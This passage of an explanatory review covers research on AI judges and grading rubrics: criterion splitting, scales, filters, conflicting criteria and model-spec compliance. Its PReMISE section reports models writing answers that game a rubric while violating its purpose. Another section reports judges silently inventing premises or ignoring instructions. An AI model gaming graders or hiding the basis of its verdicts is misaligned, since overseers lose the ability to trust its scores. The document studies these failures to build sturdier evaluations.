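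*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, found that splitting a rubric into smaller criteria made grading worse. It compared several methods on material that experts had already scored. The simplest method put the whole rubric in one prompt and asked for one score. In another, OpenAI's o4-mini split the rubric into six or nine smaller criteria, and a program tuned their weights on 85 artificial examples.

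Splitting raised GPT-4o's average error from 11.9 to 15.5 percent of the scale on school essays, and from 10.5 to 19.6 percent on replies to harmful requests, where the judge had to decide how far a model had complied. The error rose for all five models on both sets, though by only 0.2 points for GPT-4.1 on the essays.

Dev and colleagues say that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but that figure measures the benefit of a better model, because the baselines were weaker models that also used a single rubric. The evidence against splitting the rubric comes from comparing single and split rubrics within each model.

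RAND also tested a milder kind of splitting. For 48 biology questions, experts had written lists of up to 22 items that an answer should contain. The judge checked each item separately, and a program added up the results. This reduced the error of the three smaller models, with the largest drop for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 26.3 to 15.5 percent. It slightly raised the error of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Most of these differences were within the margin of error.

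Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, had two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-70B, grade answers both with one overall score and with separate scores for each criterion. They measured agreement with people using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when judge and people put all answers in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. On a test of following instructions, GPT-4o scored 0.536 with one overall score and 0.464 with separate yes-or-no questions. For one essay question, GPT-4o agreed with people more on four of five separate qualities than on the overall score, which Huynh and colleagues attribute to that question's complicated overall rubric. Llama agreed with people less on all five qualities than on the overall score, so the rubric's complexity can't be the whole explanation.

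Accuracy also depends on whether the judge splits the answer or the reference into separate claims. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) gave judges an answer and a reference, and kept the amount of instruction the same across methods. Suppose the reference lists vomiting, unusual sleepiness and a worsening headache as warning signs, and the answer lists only vomiting. A judge that checks each claim in the answer against the reference finds nothing wrong, while one that looks for each reference claim in the answer finds two missing. On one dataset where completeness mattered, judges were 12.5 to 21.3 percentage points more accurate when they split the reference than when they gave an overall verdict, and less accurate when they split the answer. On questions about common misconceptions, splitting the answer worked better, and its advantage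 over an overall verdict was significant for two judges.

| Study | Task | Judges | Standard of comparison | Effect of splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev and colleagues, parts written by a model | Essays, replies to harmful requests | Five models, mostly from OpenAI | Experts' overall scores | Worse in all ten comparisons |
| Dev and colleagues, experts' own items | Biology answers | The same five | Experts' scores from the same lists | Better for three small models, slightly worse for two larger ones |
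| Huynh and colleagues | Essays, following instructions | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1-70B | People who used the same kind of rubric | Mixed |
| Zhang | Answers with a reference | Several models | Labels built from the reference | Depends on which text the judge splits |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Chemistry exam answers | Gemini 3 Flash | Human verdicts on each item | 78.0 percent correct, with no overall score for comparison |

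Much of the conflict probably comes from differences in how the human graders scored. RAND's essay experts gave one overall score, and the single prompt used the same rubric. The split version used different questions, and combining the answers required guessing how the experts would have done it. In the chemistry exam that Rao and Callison-Burch used, the human graders had marked each item separately, so splitting matched their method. The biology questions fit this explanation, because the experts there worked from lists and splitting did no clear harm.

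Some qualities also can't be measured by adding up scores for separate parts. A polite refusal might earn points for relevance and clear writing on a nine-part rubric, even though the only question was whether the model had helped with something harmful. Nobody has tested all these explanations on the same material. Until someone does, a developer should divide the grading the way the human experts do, and be most suspicious of parts that a model generated.

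### One call per criterion

Sending each part of a criterion to the judge in a separate call can make the verdicts more independent, and it can't make the criterion more arbitrary because the wording stays the same. On the instruction-following test, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.464 with separate calls and 0.167 when it answered all the questions in one reply. For Llama, the figures were 0.445 and 0.166. Huynh and colleagues noticed that the judges leaned heavily towards "yes" when they answered all the questions together.

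The benefit was less consistent on the essays, where the judges scored 13 combinations of essay question and quality. Separate calls were significantly better for Llama on 11 of the 13, but for GPT-4o they were significantly better on six and significantly worse on four. When the judges scored all the qualities in one reply, agreement was often lower for qualities later in the list, and Huynh and colleagues suggest that order may have played a part. But language, third in the list, also had the lowest agreement when each quality had its own call, so it was probably harder to grade.

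Separate calls also multiply the work. To grade three research systems on 65 questions with two judges, Rao and Callison-Burch needed 5,586 verdicts.

### Yes-or-no answers or a scale

The hospital could turn its criterion about wording into a yes-or-no question: "Does the answer explain every medical term it uses?" This is more objective but more arbitrary, because an answer with one unexplained term fails the same way as an answer with ten. With a scale, graders can score the two differently, but they have more ways to disagree.

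Rao and Callison-Burch tested yes-or-no and graded criteria on 100 artificial chatbot conversations with known labels. Gemini 3 Flash gave the right verdict 87 percent of the time on factual accuracy, the only yes-or-no criterion. On the four graded criteria, it chose the exact level 38 to 58 percent of the time and came within one level 85 to 93 percent of the time. Because only one criterion was yes-or-no, we can't tell whether the difference comes from the format or the subject. It is also easier to match the right answer by chance with two options than with five.

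The range of numbers on a grading scale may also affect consistency. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six models scored 150 items on three scales.

| Scale | Agreement between people's average and judges' average (ICC) | Agreement among judges (ICC) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.944 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.950 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.947 |

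Judges matched people worst on the 0-to-10 scale, where they agreed best with each other, though their agreement with each other varied little between scales. The advantage of 0 to 5 over 0 to 100 is also too small to rely on, since a figure near 0.85 from 150 items has a standard error of about 0.02. The drop on the 0-to-10 scale is larger, but it came mostly from the six men. Their agreement with the judges fell from 0.839 on the 0-to-5 scale to 0.751, while the women's fell only from 0.831 to 0.805. Another dozen people might not show the same pattern.

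The best scale also varied with the task. It was 0 to 10 for MT-Bench and 0 to 100 for judging how similar two sentences were. Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so a grader could give 3.7 out of 5. The experiment therefore compared ranges of numbers and didn't test whether five levels are better than ten.

The scale still matters when comparing results. The same judge gave nearly equivalent scores on all three scales when rating toxic statements, with an average intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.949, but the figure fell to 0.740 on MT-Bench. A score of 4 out of 5 on MT-Bench may not correspond to 80 out of 100 from the same model.

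### Describing the levels and adding examples

A number means little until the author says what earns it. The hospital could define three levels for its criterion about wording and attach an example to each:

| Score | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The parent would have to look something up before acting | "Monitor him for signs of raised intracranial pressure." |
| 1 | The parent could act but would have to guess what some words mean | "Call an ambulance if he seems altered." |
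| 2 | The parent could act at once | "Call an ambulance if he vomits more than once or you can't wake him." |

These descriptions make the criterion more objective and less arbitrary than counting unexplained terms would, because each level refers to what the parent can do. Graders still have to imagine the parent, so the boundaries between levels stay somewhat vague.

Longer descriptions don't reliably help. In one of RAND's methods, a model rewrote each rubric to include more specific rules, a role for the grader and guidance on difficult cases. GPT-4.1's error hardly changed on the essays, from 13.4 to 13.1 percent, but rose from 9.8 to 43.6 percent on the replies to harmful requests. Dev and colleagues suggest that the extra detail can add noise. A description can also set the wrong standard, as "native-like facility" may have done for the judges of learners' essays.

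Examples show where a boundary lies without defining every word. On the chemistry exam, adding five graded examples raised accuracy from 78.0 to 80.7 percent, correcting 54 verdicts but making 32 others wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch balanced their examples between "met" and "not met" to avoid biasing the judge toward "met". In their chatbot test, removing the examples lowered GPT-5.4-nano's score by 2.7 percentage points but raised Llama 3.1-8B's by 2.1. They ran each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

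Huynh and colleagues added more background and three graded essays, one good, one middling and one poor. This significantly improved GPT-4o's agreement with people on all 13 combinations, compared with separate calls alone. Llama's agreement improved significantly on two and got worse on three. The examples did little to improve split grading of instruction following, perhaps because they came from other tasks with different questions. An example of good advice about a bumped head would probably be less useful to a judge grading advice about a rash.

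More examples aren't always better. The original essay rubrics came with 10 to 18 examples. Using only three lowered GPT-4o's agreement on two essay questions and raised it on another. The examples for the two questions where agreement fell included written explanations, which may have helped the judge more than the scores did.

Examples can also lead the judge to grade on irrelevant features. If every top-scoring example happens to be short, the judge may start to reward brevity. The hospital could reduce this risk by including a long answer that deserves a 2 and a short one that deserves a 0.

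### Context and the option not to answer

A criterion can also specify who the answer is for, such as "The reader is a worried parent with no medical training." Graders then don't have to decide whether to grade for a parent or a nurse, and anyone can see why the criterion penalises "intracranial". Context like this makes a criterion both more objective and less arbitrary, provided it is true of the people who will use the chatbot.

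A criterion can lose some of its meaning when a judge sees it alone. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, arranged criteria in a tree, with broad qualities at the top and specific requirements at the bottom. They edited good answers so that each broke known requirements, then tested whether two judges could identify exactly which ones were broken. Showing the judges the broader qualities above each requirement improved scores in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 4.3 percentage points. Llama 3.1-405B, for example, rose from 33.9 to 37.3 percent on answers with one broken requirement.

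Using the same tree to save work made results worse. In that version, the judge first decided which broad qualities had problems, then checked only the requirements under those qualities. If it missed a problem in a broad quality, it never checked the requirements under it.

The judge also needs the right evidence. *RubricCraft* (2026) treats the evidence given to the judge as a separate source of error from the judge and the rubric. Even good evidence may not be enough, since *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often fail to follow a reference answer that conflicts with their existing knowledge. The researchers created these conflicts by swapping the references, but a hospital that has just changed its advice could face the same problem if the judge keeps grading by the old advice. Rewording a criterion also helps little if the criterion barely affects the judge's grades,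 as with the small judge that Bagaria and colleagues tested by reversing the meaning of criteria.

Sometimes the judge lacks the evidence it needs to grade a criterion. If an answer says "Look for the signs in the picture" and the judge sees only the text, it can't tell whether the picture would make sense to a parent. Rao and Callison-Burch let the judge reply "cannot assess" instead of guessing. The developer then has to decide how to score that reply. Suppose an answer meets two of four equally weighted criteria, fails the third and can't be assessed on the fourth. It scores 67 percent if the program skips the fourth criterion and 50 percent if the program counts it as zero.

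Letting a judge answer "cannot assess" makes its verdicts more honest, but the rule for counting those verdicts can be arbitrary. Leaving them out of the score also creates a loophole if the judge applies "cannot assess" to things the graded answer left out. The rubric should state that an answer that names no warning signs fails a criterion about warning signs. "Cannot assess" should be for evidence that the judge didn't receive.

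### Testing which criteria judges can apply

Developers who generate hundreds of criteria can't refine each one by hand. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement among AI judges to decide which criteria to keep. Several judges apply a criterion to the same set of answers, and a program counts the answers on which they all agree. This count gives an estimate of *q*, the chance that the judges would be unanimous on another answer.

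With few answers, the observed share could be misleading. The method therefore starts from a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability:

$$q\sim\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta),\qquad q\mid\text{data}\sim\text{Beta}(\alpha+n_{\text{agree}},\;\beta+n_{\text{total}}-n_{\text{agree}})$$

The estimate is the mean of the second distribution:

$$\hat q=\frac{\alpha+n_{\text{agree}}}{\alpha+\beta+n_{\text{total}}}$$

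Chen and colleagues set α and β to 1, which treats every value of *q* as equally likely at the start. In effect, the program adds one imaginary unanimous answer and one imaginary split. If three judges are unanimous on 13 of 15 answers, the estimate is 14/17, or 0.82, and the criterion passes the strictest threshold they tried, 0.80. With 12 unanimous answers, the estimate is 13/17, or 0.76, and the criterion is dropped. Two unanimous answers out of two give an estimate of only 3/4, because two answers are too little evidence for a higher one.

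An earlier method kept only criteria on which the judges never disagreed, which discards many good ones. Suppose three judges each have an independent 5 percent chance of error on a perfectly clear yes-or-no criterion. They will all agree on about 86 percent of answers, so the chance that they agree on all 15 answers is only about 10 percent. The softer rule, which requires agreement on at least 13, would keep the criterion about 64 percent of the time.

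On financial tasks that called for a recommendation, the strictest threshold kept 286 of 624 criteria and raised kappa from 0.851 to 0.971. But language models produced the reference labels for these tasks, so the judges and labels could share mistakes. On legal tasks with human labels, kappa rose from 0.604 to 0.743. The legal result is more convincing evidence that the filter removes unreliable criteria, but removing them doesn't make the judges any better.

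The method needs at least three judges. It also can't detect when all the judges read a criterion the same way and people reject that reading. On the legal tasks, the judges marked 56 to 63 percent of criteria as met, while people marked 47 percent.

### Does the filter remove what matters most?

The financial filter dropped more than half of the criteria, and a gain in kappa doesn't measure how important they were. A hospital's rubric might have eight easy criteria worth one point each, such as "Mentions rest", and two difficult ones worth five points each, such as "Makes the danger clear without causing panic". If the filter drops the two difficult ones, the rubric loses 10 of its 18 points. The remaining score will be very consistent, but it will no longer measure most of what the hospital cared about.

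On the legal tasks, most of which carried high risks, unanimity among judges was a poor guide to whether their verdicts were right. The correlation between a criterion's estimated *q* and how well its verdicts matched human labels was only 0.13. On the financial tasks, the correlations with the labels were 0.56 and 0.59.

*CalibratedRubric* has a second filter, which prefers criteria that separate strong systems from weak ones. It measures the information in a criterion as

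$$I=a^2P(1-P)$$

where *P* is the chance that a system meets the criterion, and *a* is how sharply that chance rises with the system's ability. This makes ranking cheaper. On the financial recommendation tasks, 49 selected criteria reproduced the full ranking as well as 131 random ones. But a criterion that 99 percent of answers meet carries only about 4 percent as much information as one that half of them meet, for the same *a*. "Doesn't tell the parent to ignore repeated vomiting" might be such a criterion. It says little about which chatbot ranks first, yet the hospital would certainly want to know about the one answer in a hundred that fails.

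Qian and colleagues tested choosing criteria by such statistics alone, selecting revisions on which judges agreed and which separated good answers from poor ones. By their own checks, 17.8 percent of the selected revisions didn't fit the task. Removing unsuitable revisions before applying the statistics eliminated this problem and kept most of the gain in stability. Merely instructing the model to write valid, stable criteria changed little. The effect on final verdicts was small, and with every method the judges chose the answer that people preferred only about half the time.

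*RubricArmor* (2026) adds a similar check when criteria are rewritten. After one model changes a rubric to catch a fault, another compares the grades the same answer gets under the old and new versions. *RubricArmor* instructs this second model to reject restrictions that the task doesn't support and changes that would exclude valid answers. A rule such as "Has at most 150 words" should fail this check unless the task gives a reason for it. But the reviewer is also a model, and it may lack information about what the hospital's patients need.

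*LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of questions for documenting AI judges, advises researchers to design a study around its goal rather than around what the judge can do. On that principle, a criterion that judges can't apply should go back to its author for rewording. If rewording doesn't help and the criterion matters, people can grade it while the judge grades the other criteria. Deleting it is reasonable only when nobody can explain its purpose.

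### An audit with several tests

Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) wanted rubrics that developers could reuse on many prompts. In *PReMISE*, they audited rubrics from six sources, including their own method, in four ways.

In the first test, three models check whether each criterion is well formed, meaning that it measures one behaviour, is free of contradictions, depends only on things the judge can see, describes high and low scores concretely, and makes clear when it applies. "Explains clearly" would probably fail because it doesn't describe what high and low scores look like. The second test measures reliability, or how well scores agree across judges, repeated runs and paraphrases of the criterion. The third measures whether the rubric helps a judge predict which answers people prefer. In the fourth, a model writes answers designed to score at least 7 out of 10 while violating the criterion's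 purpose, and another model confirms which succeeded.

| Source of the rubric | Form (checks passed, out of 5) | Agreement between judges (alpha) | Successful attacks | Matches human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.319 | 30 percent | 68.7 percent |
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.582 | 33 percent | 68.2 percent |
| CritiQ | 4.40 | 0.358 | 44 percent | 68.1 percent |
| AutoRule | 2.12 | 0.513 | 50 percent | 68.2 percent |
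| Inverse CAI | 3.44 | 0.558 | 52 percent | 67.5 percent |
| PReMISE, first version | 4.21 | 0.531 | 46 percent | 65.0 percent |
| PReMISE, repaired against attacks | 4.39 | 0.519 | 36 percent | 64.9 percent |

No source of criteria ranked first on every measure. Judges using Inverse CAI's rubrics agreed well with each other but were the easiest to fool. AutoRule's criteria were by far the worst formed, yet they predicted people's preferences about as well as any other source's. Auto-Rubric's criteria resisted attacks best, perhaps partly because they are so narrow that only about 3 percent of them apply to a typical prompt.

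The sources also range from about 3 criteria to 26, so the table can't isolate the effect of good wording. The attack figures are approximate because a model confirmed the attacks, and people who checked its work agreed with 72.7 percent of the ones it had flagged.

Roy and colleagues could improve one property at a time. Rewriting the criteria that attackers had exploited cut successful attacks from 46 to 36 percent with almost no loss of agreement, but it did not improve the match with human preferences. Keeping only criteria that pointed the same way as those preferences raised the match from 65.0 to 68.6 percent, but lowered the score for form from 4.21 to 3.83 and alpha from 0.531 to 0.499. A developer therefore has to decide which property matters most for the job before choosing a repair.

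### Criteria that change during grading

All these methods work better if the person writing the criteria knows what to ask for, and people often learn that only by reading outputs. They need criteria to grade, but they revise those criteria as they go. Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift" in their 2024 work on EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria as people review a model's outputs. *RubricCraft* summarises the finding by saying that some criteria exist only in relation to the outputs a person has seen.

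After reading thirty answers, the hospital might discover that many tell parents to "keep an eye on him" without saying for how long. It could then add a criterion requiring a time, because a parent needs to know whether to watch the child for an hour or for two days. The hospital probably wouldn't have thought of this criterion before reading the answers, since nobody expected the chatbot to leave the time out.

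*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) criticises several grading tools for requiring criteria at the start. Its own tool, Attune, derives criteria from answers that have already been scored. It compares answers with the same score to find what they share, then compares groups with different scores to find what separates them. The resulting rules must cover every answer, including odd ones. This method can reveal standards that people apply without stating them, but it can also turn their habits into rules. If the hospital's graders happened to give low scores to informal answers, the tool might produce a criterion against informality that no parent would want.

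Drift is a problem when comparing models. If the hospital grades one chatbot's answers, adds the criterion about time, and then grades a second chatbot's answers, the second will look worse even if both make the mistake equally often. Someone who knows which chatbot wrote each answer could also unintentionally add criteria that favour one of them. Finalising the rubric before grading prevents both problems, but graders then can't correct for anything its author failed to foresee.

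The hospital can get most of both benefits by working in two stages. It first grades a practice set of answers from all the chatbots, with the chatbots' names hidden, and revises the rubric until further answers no longer lead to new criteria. It then stops changing the rubric and grades a fresh set. *LLJ Cards* also recommends checking whether criteria still fit when they are reused in a different setting, so a rubric for parents would need another practice round before the hospital used it for advice to teenagers. If an unexpected fault appears in the final set, the hospital can report it separately, add a criterion to the next version of the rubric, and regrade every chatbot's answers with that version.

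## What should a judge do when the rubric does not settle the verdict?

Two graders can agree on every criterion and still disagree about which answer is better. Pan, Xia and colleagues give an example in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*. A user asks, "How can I get to campus?" Answer A mentions walking, which is free, and the bus, which is faster for longer trips. Answer B briefly recommends one option. The rubric has four criteria that anyone can check, but it doesn't assign them weights, so a grader may use either of the two sets of weights shown here.

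| Criterion | A | B | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | met | not met | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | met | not met | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | not met | met | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | not met | met | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| **Scores** | | | A 0.70, B 0.30 | A 0.30, B 0.70 |

The rubric does not settle the verdict, because it allows either A or B to win by 0.40. A judge that chose A every time would be consistent, but its choice would be arbitrary, since nothing in the rubric favours A over B.

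### Does the rubric name a winner?

Pan and colleagues propose a test that works for any pair of answers. For each criterion *k*, let *x* be +1 if only A meets it, −1 if only B meets it, and 0 if they do equally well. If the weights *w* add up to 1, A's lead is the sum of each weight times its *x*. The test finds the smallest and largest lead over *W*, the set of all weightings that the rubric permits:

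$$\left[\min_{w\in W}\sum_k w_k x_k,\ \ \max_{w\in W}\sum_k w_k x_k\right]$$

A wins if both numbers are positive, and B wins if both are negative. Otherwise the rubric doesn't settle the verdict, as in the travel example, where A's lead runs from −0.40 to +0.40.

An author can often settle a verdict without choosing exact weights. Suppose the university wants to inform students about their options and requires the first two criteria together to carry at least 60 percent of the weight. A's lead is then at least 0.60 − 0.40, or 0.20, so A wins whatever the exact weights are.

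The Pareto rule is stricter and needs no weights. One answer wins only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. For example, a third answer could be "Walking is free, but the bus is faster. Take the bus." It has 11 words and meets all four criteria, so it beats both A and B as long as every criterion counts for something. But if two answers are each better on at least one criterion, neither wins, even if one is better on nine criteria and the other on one.

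A conflict between criteria differs from a tie because choosing weights would produce a winner, whereas two answers that meet the same criteria are equal under any weights. A judge that can only name a winner or answer "tie" can't report which case it found. Weighted scores also let strengths make up for faults. If a dangerous dose should fail an answer regardless of its other merits, the rubric's author has to state that as a separate rule.

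### What judges do when criteria conflict

To see whether judges respect these limits, Pan and colleagues built a test from simple questions, such as whether 66 or 11 is larger. Each answer met or failed each of five criteria, which covered correctness, completeness, format, length and the use of a required word. A program checked every answer, so the researchers knew which criteria favoured which answer.

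In the first experiment, the judges received the Pareto rule and a list showing which answer each criterion favoured, so they didn't have to read the answers. The instructions were to reply "underdetermined" to any conflict, and not to invent weights or count which answer led on more criteria. Six open-weight models, run without step-by-step reasoning, gave the right verdict on every pair with a clear winner and every exact tie, but they named winners on 9 to 81 percent of the 1,345 conflicts.

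The researchers then swapped the two answers. In 577 cases a model chose the same answer both times, and that answer always led on more criteria, so these choices matched the majority vote that the instructions had banned. Many other choices depended on the order of the answers. GLM-4-9B, the worst of the six models, picked the first answer in both orders on 766 conflicts.

Most judges are not told to withhold a verdict when the rubric doesn't settle it. When a prompt asked only which response was better overall and allowed a tie, the six models named a winner in 97 to 100 percent of the 849 conflicts studied.

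Reasoning nearly eliminated the errors on bare lists. Three models with reasoning turned on, two of them from the original six, broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 verdicts on conflicts. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol also followed the rule when it had to read the answers itself. It judged 200 conflicts in both orders and replied "underdetermined" all 400 times.

The result changed when the prompt left the trade-offs open. GPT-6.1-sol could still reply "underdetermined", but it named a winner in 176 of the 400 cases. In 119 of them, or 29.8 percent of the 400, it never stated the premise that decided the matter, such as "completeness matters more than length". How often it named a winner depended heavily on the count of criteria:

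| Criteria favouring each answer | Cases | Share in which GPT-6.1-sol named a winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 1 | 148 | 5 percent |
| 2 against 2 | 24 | 8 percent |
| 2 against 1 | 156 | 66 percent |
| 3 against 2 | 6 | 83 percent |
| 3 against 1 | 42 | 83 percent |
| 4 against 1 | 24 | 96 percent |

Whenever one answer led on more criteria, the model either chose that answer or named no winner. Counting criteria gives them equal weight, which may be sensible but can produce badly wrong verdicts. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France loses under equal weights to a wrong answer because the wrong one includes a heading and a friendly closing.

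The 29.8 percent comes from artificial tasks. GPT-6.1-sol stated its premise more often when it judged ordinary chatbot answers, doing so in 29 of the 36 cases where it named a winner despite a conflict. Pan and colleagues took these answers from MultiPref, a collection of answers that people had compared on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

On 23 of the pairs of ordinary answers, four people all agreed on which criteria favoured which answer, and the criteria conflicted. Even with the Pareto rule in the prompt, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 verdicts on these pairs, and Qwen3.8-27B in 35 of 46. Both models applied the rule correctly to their own verdicts on the criteria. They named winners because they judged one answer to be at least as good on every criterion, while the people had seen a conflict.

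When the Pareto rule picks a winner from one person's verdicts on the criteria, another person may still reject that winner. Pan and colleagues found that the rule contradicted a person's overall choice in only 0.6 percent of 2,707 comparisons when they applied it to that person's own verdicts, but in 28.8 percent when they used the average verdicts of three other people.

### Why better reasoning can't supply a missing trade-off

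A judge that reasons well can notice that criteria conflict, but it can't deduce from the rubric how much each one should count. In the travel example, the right weights depend on whether the student wants to know the options or just be told what to do. Neither the question nor the rubric contains that information.

A capable judge can often make a good guess from the purpose of the task. Hardly anyone would want a heading to matter more than a wrong capital city, and a judge that refused to say so would be of little use. But the guess adds a premise that the rubric's author didn't write, and another capable judge might add a different one. If the judge writes "I preferred A because options matter more than brevity here", the rubric's author can see the premise and correct it. Pan and colleagues call verdicts that omit the premise "silent value completion". Such a verdict may match what people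 want, but nobody can check whether it does so for the right reason.

### Can weights be right or wrong?

Once a rubric's author has set exact weights, a program can find the winner of any pair that isn't exactly tied. But the weights can still be arbitrary. Even equal weights make the result depend on how the author happened to divide the criteria. *Not All Criteria Matter* illustrates this with two answers about longer opening hours. One explains both benefits and drawbacks, but the other, which is less informative, wins because its recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria. Splitting a quality into three parts, as many checklist tools do, can unintentionally triple its weight.

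Weights can also be checked against expert opinion. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* treats them as a claim about relative importance and suggests two tests. In the first, a panel of experts rates how necessary each criterion is, and a rank correlation measures how closely the weights follow the experts' ranking. A negative correlation means that the rubric tends to give more credit for less essential criteria. The second test measures how much of the total score an answer can still earn if it fails one core criterion and meets all the others. For example, if a hospital's rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and one is telling the patient when to seek emergency care, an answer that leaves this out can still score 90 percent.

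Even well-chosen weights may not have the intended effect, because a weight matters only when answers differ on its criterion. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) compared a benchmark's official importance weights with equal weights in ten settings. The official weights lowered accuracy in four settings and left it unchanged in two. Weights learned by a small network from labelled examples raised accuracy in nine of the ten, but this method needs those labels and can overfit to them.

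Other studies found that the choice of weights made little difference. Qian and colleagues kept the criteria and verdicts fixed, changed only how a program combined them, and found that no method gave a consistent improvement. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) tried four alternative weightings, and each ranked its three AI research agents in the same order. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on investment-banking tasks, tripled the weight of each category of criteria in turn, and no model moved more than one place in the ranking.

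These results mostly concern averages over many tasks. A stronger model usually does better on most criteria, so it stays ahead under many weightings. Conflicts on particular tasks also partly cancel out. Exact weights therefore matter less for ranking models than for choosing between two particular answers.

### Judging compliance with a model specification

A single rule can also leave a verdict open if its wording is ambiguous or vague. AI companies face this problem when they use judges to check whether a model follows its written specification. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested this with OpenAI's Model Spec in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated requests that force a model to choose between two values. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50 percent,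 with no caveats.

Three judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each read the complete Model Spec and assessed 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models. Claude flagged 48.1 percent as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 36.5 percent and o3 35.5 percent. Pairs of judges agreed on 68 to 77 percent of responses, whereas judges flagging at random at these rates would agree about half the time. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more graders, was 0.42.

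The researchers checked the disagreements and concluded that most came from different readings of the Spec rather than from oversights. They describe three in detail:

| Request | Response | Reason to pass it | Reason to fail it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change | Provides one | o3: it contains no false science | Claude: leaving out well-established theories is inaccurate |
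| A bank's exact method for assessing loan risk | Gives a simplified teaching example | Claude: it is educational and reveals no secrets | o3: it gives financial advice without a disclaimer |
| A great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust, rewritten in slang and emojis | Declines | Gemini: an assistant may politely push back when a request goes against the user's interests | Claude: users may have their own material transformed |

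Each of these cases needs a different change to the Spec. For the curriculum, OpenAI would have to decide whether "factual" rules out misleading omissions or only false statements. The loan case needs a clearer boundary between financial advice and education. In the Holocaust case, two principles conflict, so the Spec would need to give one priority.

Some conflicts may leave a model with no compliant response. If a user asks for risky information that could have a legitimate research use, answering may break a safety rule, while refusing may break the instruction to assume the best intentions. On the requests where the responses of OpenAI's five models differed most, the majority of judges flagged all five responses 9.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent where they differed least. But Zhang and colleagues counted "ambiguous" verdicts together with "non-compliant" ones, so the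 9.7 percent includes responses on which the Spec was unclear. The requests were also designed to be difficult, and judges would probably agree more often about everyday ones.

### Borrowing methods of interpretation from law

Courts have ways to limit how differently judges can read open wording. They rank laws, so that a constitution overrides an ordinary statute, they follow earlier decisions, and they use general principles for reading a text. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such reading principles would help AI judges. This is the experiment on "humanity's benefit" that Gur-Arieh and colleagues criticise.

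Five open-weight models decided whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. On 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy:

$$D=-\sum_y p_y\log_2 p_y$$

Here *p* is the share of judges that gave verdict *y*. With five judges, *D* is 0 when all agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

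They then took the five most disputed rules and gave judges one of 12 instructions on how to read them. One instruction told judges to read the rule narrowly, by its text, and another to read it broadly, by its purpose. The other ten came from more specific legal principles. Judges without an instruction disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on all five rules, but no single instruction worked best for every rule. Many reduced disagreement on "minimize assumptions about the user", while only a few did so on "humanity's benefit". A developer therefore has to test each instruction on each rule and decide whether the rule's purpose supports a narrow or a broad reading.

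He and colleagues also had a model rewrite rules until different readings gave the same verdict. One rule required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The new version only prohibited responses that "promote or condone" them, and average disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027, probably because most conversations have nothing to do with torture. A literal reader could fail a pasta recipe under the old rule for not opposing torture, but the recipe clearly passes the new one.

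The new wording turns the rule from a duty into a prohibition, so a neutral answer to a question about torture would now pass, though most of the seven people who reviewed the wording saw no substantial change in meaning. If the rule's author wanted the model to speak against torture, the clearer rule fails to require it. The method doesn't guarantee agreement with what the author intended, as He and colleagues acknowledge. They also tested the rewritten rules with only one judge model, which they prompted to read each rule in 12 ways.

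### Allowing graders more than one rating

When a criterion allows more than one correct rating, most studies still make graders choose one. Guerdan and colleagues show that forcing a choice can lead a developer to pick the wrong judge, because people and models may choose differently even when they see the same two possibilities.

Suppose people rate 100 comments for toxicity. They find 60 clearly harmless, 20 clearly toxic, and 20 toxic on one reasonable reading but harmless on another. When they have to choose, they call these ambiguous 20 harmless. One AI judge identifies both readings but calls the 20 toxic when forced to choose. Another identifies only the harmless reading and rates the 20 clearly harmless.

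| | Agreement with people when each must choose one rating | Agreement when each may give every reasonable rating |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that sees both readings | 80 percent | 100 percent |
| Judge that misses one reading | 100 percent | 80 percent |

A website that wants to remove anything arguably toxic needs the first judge, but the usual comparison would select the second. Across 11 rating tasks and nine models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges chosen in the usual way performed up to 31 percent worse than judges chosen by their method. On one toxicity task, the best judge ranked second worst when everyone had to choose a single rating.

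These figures depend on an assumption about how often people would have accepted a second rating, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers tried a range of values for this rate. The problem is plausible, but its usual size is unknown.

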